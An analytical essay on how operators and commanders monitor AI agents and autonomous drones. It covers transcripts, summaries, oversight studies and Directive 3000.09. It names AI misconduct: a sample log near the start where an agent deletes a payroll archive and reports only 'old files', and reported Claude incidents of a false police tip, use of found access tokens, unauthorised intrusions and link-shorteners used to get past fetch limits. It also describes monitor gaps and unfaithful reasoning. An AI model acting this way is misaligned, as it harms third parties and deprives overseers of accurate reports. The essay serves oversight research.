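| 2.14.09 | Result | Archive 24 GB, logs 6 GB, payroll 5 GB |
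| 2.14.15 | Message to a helper agent | Is anything using the archive? |
| 2.14.40 | Message from the helper | No program has opened it for 30 days. |
| 2.14.48 | Message | The archive is not needed, so I will delete it. |
| 2.14.49 | Tool call | Delete the archive |
| 2.14.58 | Result | 1,408 files deleted |
| 2.15.02 | Final message | Done. I removed old files and freed 24 GB. |

The deleted archive held last year's payroll records. The nightly programs never open them, so the helper's answer was correct. The agent made its mistake at 2.14.48, when it inferred "not needed" from "unopened for 30 days". A careful reader can find that step, but even the full transcript doesn't show what was in the folder, because the agent never looked. The operator would need a list of the deleted files, from the disk or a backup, to discover the loss.

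On a timeline, each step is a bar whose length shows how long it took. The helper's check is the longest at 25 seconds, and the deletion takes nine. This helps show where an agent got stuck or which agents worked at the same time. But the bars don't show what each step did, so a nine-second deletion looks the same as a nine-second search.

A tree of sub-tasks shows how the agent divided the work:

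```
Free 20 GB on computer nine: done
├─ Find the largest folders: done
├─ Check whether anything uses the archive (helper): done
└─ Delete the archive: done
```

The tree leaves out the times and the exact wording of the question and answer. An operator would be reassured to see that the agent had checked before deleting, but would not see that it had checked the wrong thing.

The one-line summary would be "Freed 24 GB on computer nine by removing old files." This is true, but it omits the archive, the helper and the leap from one to the other. An operator with twenty such lines to read would probably move on to the next.

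### Recording standards and displays for several agents

Displays can only show what the software records. The agent conventions in OpenTelemetry, the open standard that DARPA required in the AI Cyber Challenge, define a record for each model call, tool use and agent run. A display can draw the timeline from each record's start and end times, and the tree from its reference to the step that started it.

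In late 2025 the conventions were still officially in development. They left out the text of messages and the details of tool calls unless someone chose to include them, because both can be private and very long. With those settings, the night shift's record would show that the agent had used a tool for nine seconds, but not which folder it had deleted.

According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming agent, Claude Code, can send OpenTelemetry data but omits the text of users' requests by default. It records whether each tool call went ahead, and whether a person or a stored setting made that decision. This helps anyone who later needs to work out whether a human approved an action.

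The simplest display for several agents gives each one its own transcript. In early 2026 Anthropic added an experimental feature to Claude Code in which a team of agents works from a shared task list. The user can switch between agents or open a pane for each, but five panes of scrolling text are no easier to follow than five separate screens. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an alternative called Agentflow, which draws a live coding session as a branching graph of tool calls and helper agents.

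Agentflow and several similar tools, including IBM's Agent Trajectory Explorer, let people see what an agent is doing but give them no way to redirect it. In the terms that Johnson and colleagues used, they provide observability without directability. Other tools combine the two. ResearStudio streams a research agent's plan and actions to a screen where the user can step in, and AGDebugger lets a developer go back to an earlier message between agents, edit it, and run the team again from there. On the night shift, an operator could change "Is anything using the archive?" to "What is in the archive?" and see whether the agent still deleted it. (The operator would have to do this on a copy, since resetting the conversation doesn't restore the files.)

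### How well people follow the record

People who build these systems don't agree on what they want to see. In interviews with early adopters who build multi-agent systems, *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) found that "transparency" meant at least eight things, from help with debugging to regulatory compliance. One builder wanted a directed graph of the agents' interactions, and suggested group chats or flow diagrams as familiar formats. A group chat shows the agents' wording, which a graph leaves out, but it would soon become unreadable with ten busy agents.

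*From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared VibeTrace, a graphical display, with the ordinary terminal log of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Twenty people with experience of coding agents, aged 24 on average, answered questions about ten excerpts from real coding sessions. Each excerpt was available in both formats, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two questionnaires. They concluded from accuracy and response times that the graphical display helped people understand what the agent had done, find errors and work out their causes.

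The result is encouraging for diagnosis but is weaker evidence for live supervision, because the participants had finished excerpts to read and knew from the question what to look for. An operator supervising a live system has neither advantage and must first suspect that something is wrong.

A single model's long reasoning poses a similar problem. *ReTrace* (2025) turned language models' written reasoning into interactive diagrams, and its participants went from passively reading the model's steps to actively exploring them. One participant had not realised how much time the model spent re-evaluating its work. A diagram makes such repetition obvious but doesn't show whether it was wasted effort or a sensible check.

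In their 2025 study of AGDebugger, Epperson and colleagues first interviewed five developers, who found it hard to review long conversations between agents and locate the errors. Fourteen people then tried the tool and made good use of its ability to reset a conversation, which suggests that people learn what caused a failure partly by changing something and trying again. They can rarely do this with a live system that deletes files or sends emails.

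### How often people approve and interrupt

Researchers asked the participants in these studies to look at a record, but usage data from coding agents gives some idea of what people do unprompted.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its requests for permission. Users who read every request would also approve most of them, since most are for harmless things such as running a test. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people read a request before approving it.

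Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between a person's message and its next stop.)

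Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. This seems plausible, and other automated systems have gone through the same shift. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. Interruptions are an imperfect sign of attention anyway, because a user who watches closely and sees nothing wrong interrupts no more than one who isn't watching.

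People checked finished code more carefully than permission requests, at least in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues at the research organisation METR followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 tasks on software they knew well. When using AI tools, the programmers accepted less than 44% of the generated code and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the tools' output. They knew the software expertly and would have to keep working with the result. An operator who approves a command at night may have neither the knowledge nor the time to check it as carefully, and agents now produce far more work for each person to check.

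### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed four kinds of action that its Claude models should not have taken. The models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The cases are a good test of transcripts as a way to monitor agents, because the transcripts recorded the actions and the difficulty was getting somebody to read them.

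The best-documented case began with an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, left the name and contact fields blank, and submitted the form. The page did not describe a culprit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

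Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next:

| Date | Days after the tip | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | 0 | The tip enters the police's records, and the email about it goes to spam |
| 28 September | 72 | Anthropic finds the tip in its test records and stops the test |
| 7 October | 81 | Anthropic notifies the police |
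| 8 October | 82 | The two meet, and officers find the tip in their records |
| 9 October | 83 | Anthropic publishes its report |

Anthropic dates its notice to 8 October, but the police and most press accounts give 7 October. Both organisations had a record of the tip from the first night, but nobody at either had read it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until the company told them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

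Bot Mutiny reports that the test's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or submitting "anything destructive". They did not forbid submitting forms. A reviewer checking the transcript against those rules might therefore have approved it, unless they also considered where the form was going.

Novaknown attributes the long wait to the order of the review. Anthropic began going through old transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving lower-risk tests such as this one until last. This order was reasonable because the cybersecurity tests had produced real break-ins, but it also meant that how soon a transcript was reviewed depended on how dangerous its test had seemed beforehand. What Anthropic calls its technical review took the remaining nine days, although the company had understood enough on the first of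 those days to shut the test down.

Claude agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, 19 of them in August, according to press reports that Novaknown cites. The department processed none of them. If somebody had found the police tip within a week, Anthropic might have tightened its other tests on real forms before August.

### Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts

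Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes the company's searches for cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. In July the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, more than any team of people could have read, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling records for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

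Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to spend one minute on each.

This search found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic found the false tip. The two findings are compatible even if the search covered that transcript, because Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins. Similarly, the automated monitors in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* check transcripts for escapes from sandboxes, the closed environments where tests normally run. The model in Philadelphia did not need to escape, since its task was to use live web pages.

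A list of every form the agents had submitted to outside websites, with the address and text of each, would have been a useful addition. Software can compile one from the tool calls without judging severity. A person who saw PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com on it would have needed little else from the transcript to see the problem.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests. It has also built tools that, as Bot Mutiny reports, blocked all of the described cases when the company tried them. Blocking those cases is a sensible minimum, but the company already knew what they looked like. It is still unclear how quickly it would notice a new kind of mistake.

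### When the stated reason is not the cause

Language models can give unreliable accounts of their own behaviour. Experiments have shown this by planting a cause for what a model does and checking whether the model mentions it. These accounts can mislead people reading a transcript, who will naturally look to the agent's own words for the reason behind an action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, the model justified its answer some other way. These incomplete explanations also tended to be longer, so readers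 could not treat detail as a sign of honesty.

A model's explanation of its reasoning can be wrong without any intent to mislead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, an explanation it had learned separately from its own way of adding.

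These tests used older models and short questions, and written reasoning may be more revealing on longer tasks. Later in 2025, METR repeated the hint experiments with hints that were hard to use, and found that the models' reasoning nearly always revealed them. A model can't easily solve a long puzzle without writing anything down, though it can follow a professor's opinion that way. An agent's written reasoning is therefore probably more trustworthy about how it carried out a complicated job than about why it made a quick choice, such as deciding that an archive was "not needed".

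One way to check an agent's stated reason is to change the circumstance it refers to and run the agent again. In the cybersecurity incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, which could explain why they attacked a real company. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm, so the belief that nothing was real cannot have been the whole cause. Anthropic published that incident's transcript so that others could examine it.

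The explanation for the false tip also calls for caution. Anthropic thinks the model "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone, but adds that its view may change. This explanation fits the task, which asked for examples. A stronger test would be to run the same task many times, telling the model that the forms are live, and count how often it still invents a witness. The operator of a working system usually can't wait for such an experiment, so it makes sense to judge what the model did before trying to determine why.

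### When a second model writes the summary

Agents produce so much text that people increasingly read a machine's summary of it, and sometimes the summary is all they can get. According to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude 4 models, released in 2025, developers normally receive a summary of a model's reasoning, written by a different model. The reasoning is itself the first model's account of what it is doing, so an operator may be reading a second model's version of that account.

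An agent's summary can misstate events. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined nearly 5,000 machine-written summaries of scientific texts and found them almost five times as likely as human experts' summaries to generalise beyond the original. An agent's summary that changes "unopened for 30 days" to "not needed" contains the same kind of error, though the rate may differ for transcripts. Misstatements may also not always be accidental, since the failures in Anthropic's 2026 case studies include an agent mislabelling a transcript.

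Models have also struggled to find what went wrong in an agent's run. For the TRAIL benchmark, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had people mark the errors in 148 records of agent runs. The best model they tried scored 11% at finding the errors and naming their type. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) used failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Its best method for naming the agent responsible was right about 54% of the time, and its best for finding the decisive step about 14%. Models have improved a lot since then, so the exact scores are out of date, but *AgentGUI* still cited TRAIL in July 2026 as evidence that raw records are hard for models as well as people.

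Requiring evidence makes misstatements easier to catch. *Insights Generator* (2026) uses models to look for patterns across large collections of agents' records. Its instructions require at least eight pieces of evidence for each finding, each including the record's number, a word-for-word quotation and a short explanation. The models may not generalise from a comparison of fewer than 20 records, and may claim high confidence only with more than 100. *LEDGER* (2026) does something similar for single agents, using graphs to connect an agent's claims to evidence in its record. With either system, a person can check a claim in seconds without reading the whole transcript.

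Supporting a summary with quotations from the record does much less to prevent omissions. In one of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude Mythos 5 opened a configuration file for a local government's online property map. The file contained access tokens that still worked, and the model queried the map's server with them. "Retrieved the property records" would be an accurate summary, and a summariser could support it with an exact quotation from the result, but the reader would have no reason to ask how the agent got access. Even a very good summariser that reports 98% of serious events will miss one a month on average if there are 50 a month.

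Ordinary software can fill part of this gap by counting certain tool calls and printing the totals beside the summary. On the night shift, the line would read "Freed 24 GB on computer nine by removing old files. Files deleted: 1,408. Backed up first: 0." The zero should make an operator open the transcript while the previous night's backup still exists. But somebody has to choose what to count. The people who wrote the Philadelphia test had not thought to rule out forms, so they might not have thought to count them either. A broader rule, such as listing everything an agent sends, changes or deletes outside its own workspace, depends less on guessing the next mistake but gives the operator more to read.

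## What a commander needs to see

A list of everything a system changes may suit the operator who looks after it, but a commander with twenty systems could not read twenty such lists. The lists also wouldn't help much with the commander's decisions. The operator decides whether to correct or stop a system, while the commander decides where to use it, how to limit its area, timing, targets and authority, and how much risk to accept.

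### One mission on two displays

Suppose eight armed drones guard a harbour entrance from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. They may attack uncrewed boats carrying explosives, but only inside a marked area that ends two kilometres short of a ferry route. One operator watches the drones. The commander approved the mission and is responsible for three others the same night. Their displays could divide the information like this:

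| | Operator's display | Commander's display |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Each drone's position, task and next action | How many drones are working, returning or silent |
| Limits in force | The limits stored in each drone, and how close it is to them | The limits the commander approved, and any drone whose stored limits differ |
| Departures from limits | Which drone is outside, how far, and whether it is turning back | The night's departures, their causes and who allowed them |
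| Means of stopping | Which commands each drone can still receive, and how long they take to work | Whether somebody can still stop every drone, and until when |
| Age of the data | Time since each drone's last report | The oldest report behind the summary |
| Grounds for action | The image and the reason behind an attack | Anything that has changed since approval, such as a late ferry |

Most of the commander's column compares the mission as approved with the mission as it is now. For example, if the commander approved the mission on the assumption that the last ferry would dock at eleven, the commander needs to know if it is running late. The operator's display may show no problem, because the delay isn't a drone fault.

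Old data limits what either display can properly show. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers 25 metres a second, so if its last report is 40 seconds old, it may be a kilometre from its symbol. If the symbol is 800 metres inside the boundary, the label "inside the area" could be wrong. The label "inside the area at 2.13.20" would be correct and would take up hardly more room.

The screen should show some of the commander's most useful information before the mission starts. Suppose a drone is set to keep its course for 90 seconds after losing radio contact, then turn back. It covers 2,250 metres in that time, so a drone that loses contact at the boundary could cross the ferry route. The commander can't change the setting once the drone is out of contact, but a commander who sees this figure before launch can shorten the wait to 60 seconds, which cuts the distance to 1,500 metres.

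### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

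The directive requires the interface between people and these weapons to be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The example about who does what improves on the earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which required only that operators understand the interface. The example describes almost exactly what was missing at the Patriot battery where an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without expecting them to fire. The 2012 version also required "traceable" feedback where the current directive requires "transparent" feedback, and the current directive defines neither word. Paul Scharre, in notes for CNAS (2023), a Washington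 research centre, points out another new requirement, that the technology and its data sources be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. He connects this with the spread of neural networks, which are often hard to explain.

The directive's detailed interface rules mention operators but not commanders. Elsewhere, the directive requires the armed services to train commanders to understand what a system can and cannot do, and requires the heads of the major commands to use each system in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. A commander could meet these duties with a good briefing and no display. The directive does not require a screen that compares the approved limits with those stored in the weapon.

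The directive also sets no maximum delay. It comes closest in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a drone can attack every five seconds and the total delay is ten seconds, it can make two attacks before a correction takes effect. Whether that is acceptable depends on the targets, so someone has to work out the maximum delay for each mission.

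The rule is firmer for limits of time and place. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A harbour drone chasing a boat towards the boundary would have to break off or request input. It can't request input when the radio is down, so the commander should know which response the designers chose.

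Before the Pentagon fields most new autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that the interface and training allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement. Weapons that defend occupied bases against urgent attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment, so the harbour drones might well qualify. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The interface rules still apply in both cases, but those officials don't check compliance. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to the program on the night shift.

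The 2023 text was still the Pentagon's policy in mid-2026. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a more ambitious proposal, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June as part of its draft defence bill. The proposal would write the existing review into law and require that people can supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The people in control would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

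This is a committee's draft, not law, and "adequate" leaves the same gap as "transparent". The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work as expected. This year the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A record of what was on the commander's screen at each decision would be a useful addition. Without it, investigators might know why the software chose a target but not what the commander could have known, which Pew considered the fair standard for judging people.

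### A new command and a faster list of targets

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM, on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, the highest level of command below the Pentagon's leadership. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) says it will focus on advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services.

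*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of 30 November, the Pentagon intended to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act in time. The other milestones Vincent lists cover guidance to the forces, career fields for robotics specialists and talks with Congress, and none covers what commanders will see.

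The approved mission is largely to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, though it also includes delivering "persistent combat power". If the new command mostly supplies machines to others, its commander will need a different display from the commander at the harbour. Suppose 3 of 400 drones in one region turn back late after losing contact, and 5 of 600 do so in another. Each regional commander sees a few isolated faults, but someone who can see all eight, with the software version beside each, may notice that the version is the same. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply this information.

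Another new system works much closer to the decision to use force. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes software agents that would present commanders with possible targets, and reports continuing concerns about the agents' power and governance. An option produced within seconds may still depend on a photograph from yesterday, so each option needs the date of its oldest important evidence. The commander also needs to see whether several options depend on the same report, because a mistake in that report could make all of them wrong.

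Lacey (2026) writes in *Humanity's Last Order* that Maven, the Pentagon's system for combining intelligence and choosing targets, made targeting five times faster, and that adding the language model Claude made it a further ten times faster. Lacey says this allowed the planning and execution of more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. Lacey also repeats reports that, early in the war in Gaza, Israeli commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on targets identified by software.

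The number of strikes in Iran does not by itself explain such short decisions. There were about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. Spending ten minutes reviewing each would take 57 hours of work a day, enough for about seven officers on eight-hour shifts. Real reviews involve more people, and some targets move before a review is finished. Still, for planned strikes at this rate, the time available for a decision seems to depend as much on staffing as on the speed of the software.

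### Does a live display give the commander control?

To control a system, a commander must know what it is doing. A live display can provide that knowledge in time for the commander to act on it.

Limits on an autonomous system can give a commander some control without any live knowledge of what it is doing. A drone with two missiles and 40 minutes of battery power can make at most two strikes, and none after 40 minutes, even if nobody is watching. Such limits do not make the drone choose the right boat, and the commander still has to know whether they work. But the commander can learn whether the limits work from tests before the mission, so the claim that control requires knowledge is a better argument for knowing the system well than for having a live view.

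Whether a display can inform people in time depends on the threat. In *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), an essay on a US Army blog, James Giordano and Elise Annett use the term "cognitive compression" for the shrinking interval between sensing and action, which leaves people less time to intervene. They expect some decisions to take fractions of a second, which is too fast for a person watching a display to help. But if the harbour's sensors detect an explosive boat six kilometres away, moving at 15 metres a second, it will take 400 seconds to arrive. That gives an operator plenty of time to look at it, and the commander may have enough too.

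Those 400 seconds are only useful if the data arrives. An enemy who can jam the drones' radios can blank the display at the start of an attack, when the commander most needs it. Even a summary that arrives on time can hide one dangerous drone among seven safe ones. Spare radio links and alerts about individual drones reduce both problems, though an enemy will look for ways around them.

The weakest premise is that the commander can act on the knowledge. Suppose the harbour's operator needs 15 seconds to recognise a fault and 5 seconds to stop a drone flying at 25 metres a second. The drone travels 500 metres in that time. The commander, who has been looking at another mission, needs 60 seconds to understand the problem and 30 to reach the operator, and it takes another 10 for the operator to send the command and the drone to respond. In those 100 seconds the drone travels 2.5 kilometres,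 which is more than the distance between the marked area and the ferry route.

A stop button on the commander's desk would remove the need for the 30-second call. But the commander could then stop a drone that the operator was using against a boat the commander had not noticed. The commander would still need a reason to press the button. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held its fire but had little reason to doubt what the screen showed. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon directive lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the possible causes of failure.

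Even if every premise were true, the argument would depend almost entirely on the last one. Under the first premise, control requires knowledge, but the conclusion follows only if knowledge is enough. Control also requires a working command link, the authority to use it, sufficient time and a sound reason to intervene. A display can show whether the link works and how much time is left, but it can't provide a link or more time. The Senate committee's draft avoids this mistake by requiring monitoring data and a means of intervention separately.

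A live display can still give a commander control over slower decisions. The commander at the harbour probably can't save a boat from a mistaken attack that is seconds away, but after seeing three near misses in an hour, they can halt the mission or move the boundary before a fourth.

### Watching, setting limits or waiting for exceptions

The Senate committee's draft, which draws partly on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, favours live supervision. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's provision is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The main advantage of watching live is that people can catch mistakes nobody thought to forbid. A person would recognise a late ferry as a problem even if the drones' instructions didn't mention ferries.

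Live supervision requires attention that people find hard to sustain, and it can draw a commander into the operator's work. Suppose drone 5 approaches an unfamiliar boat, and the commander opens the drone's camera and starts suggesting turns. The operator then waits for the next suggestion before acting. Meanwhile, nobody is comparing the limits with the ferry timetable or commanding the other three missions. If the drone hits the wrong boat, it will be harder to establish who was directing it. Even conscientious commanders can get drawn in this way, because live video of one boat is much more absorbing than a table of limits.

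Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, prefers to set limits beforehand. Nichols wants commanders to treat software agents as subordinates, qualify them for particular tasks, give them clear intent and build trust by observing how they perform when cut off from command. Humans would hold all authority and own all risk. This approach follows the military tradition of mission command, in which commanders say what they want and let subordinates decide how to do it. It also lets the system keep working when the enemy jams the radio.

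As evidence, Nichols describes dozens of agents in a home basement that search for underpriced computer hardware. They show that agents can work within a commander's intent while the commander is away, but a bad purchase is much easier to correct than a mistaken attack. The METR test results that Nichols cites are more useful because they show that a task's difficulty for a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

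A commander deciding whether to approve an agent should see its results for each task, including the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds only 61% of the time would still succeed in six attempts out of six about 5% of the time, so a perfect record over six attempts doesn't establish that an agent is reliable. Even a long record of success covers only the conditions that were tested.

Lacey goes further than Nichols, arguing that any military that insists on having people approve or supervise each action will lose once AI can match humans at every cognitive task. Officers would then need to understand war deeply enough to express the right intent before the fighting starts. This argument is strongest for an opening battle between two automated forces, where a pause of a few seconds could be fatal, and much weaker for the harbour, where the boat takes more than six minutes to arrive.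 The more general risk is that limits set beforehand reflect what the commander expected to happen. A later review can correct them for the next night, but that would be too late if a ferry had already been attacked.

Reporting by exception, in which the commander is alerted only when something departs from the plan, is a compromise between watching everything and waiting for a report in the morning. The screen for the underground robots already worked partly this way. Directive 3000.09 leaves room for the same approach by allowing a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to request operator input. One commander can then cover several missions and has less reason to keep watching the operator's screen.

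The software or its programmers must then determine what counts as an exception. If the rules don't cover ferries, a late ferry produces no message. Rules that are too loose produce too many messages. Twenty missions that each report three exceptions an hour would interrupt the commander once a minute.

A screen with no exceptions may also mean that the monitoring software has crashed, so the commander's display should count the checks as well as the exceptions. If the software checks each of the eight drones every ten seconds, the line should read "0 exceptions in 2,880 checks in the past hour, last check 6 seconds ago". Staff can also send a harmless test exception at an unannounced time each night and see whether it reaches the commander.

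At the harbour, it would make sense for the operator to watch live while the commander sets the limits and receives a few exceptions. The limits should cover failures that happen too fast for either of them to react to. To understand an exception, the commander may need to open a drone's camera feed. The display could keep the other three missions visible beside the feed, show the operator that the commander is watching, and clearly label who controls the drone.
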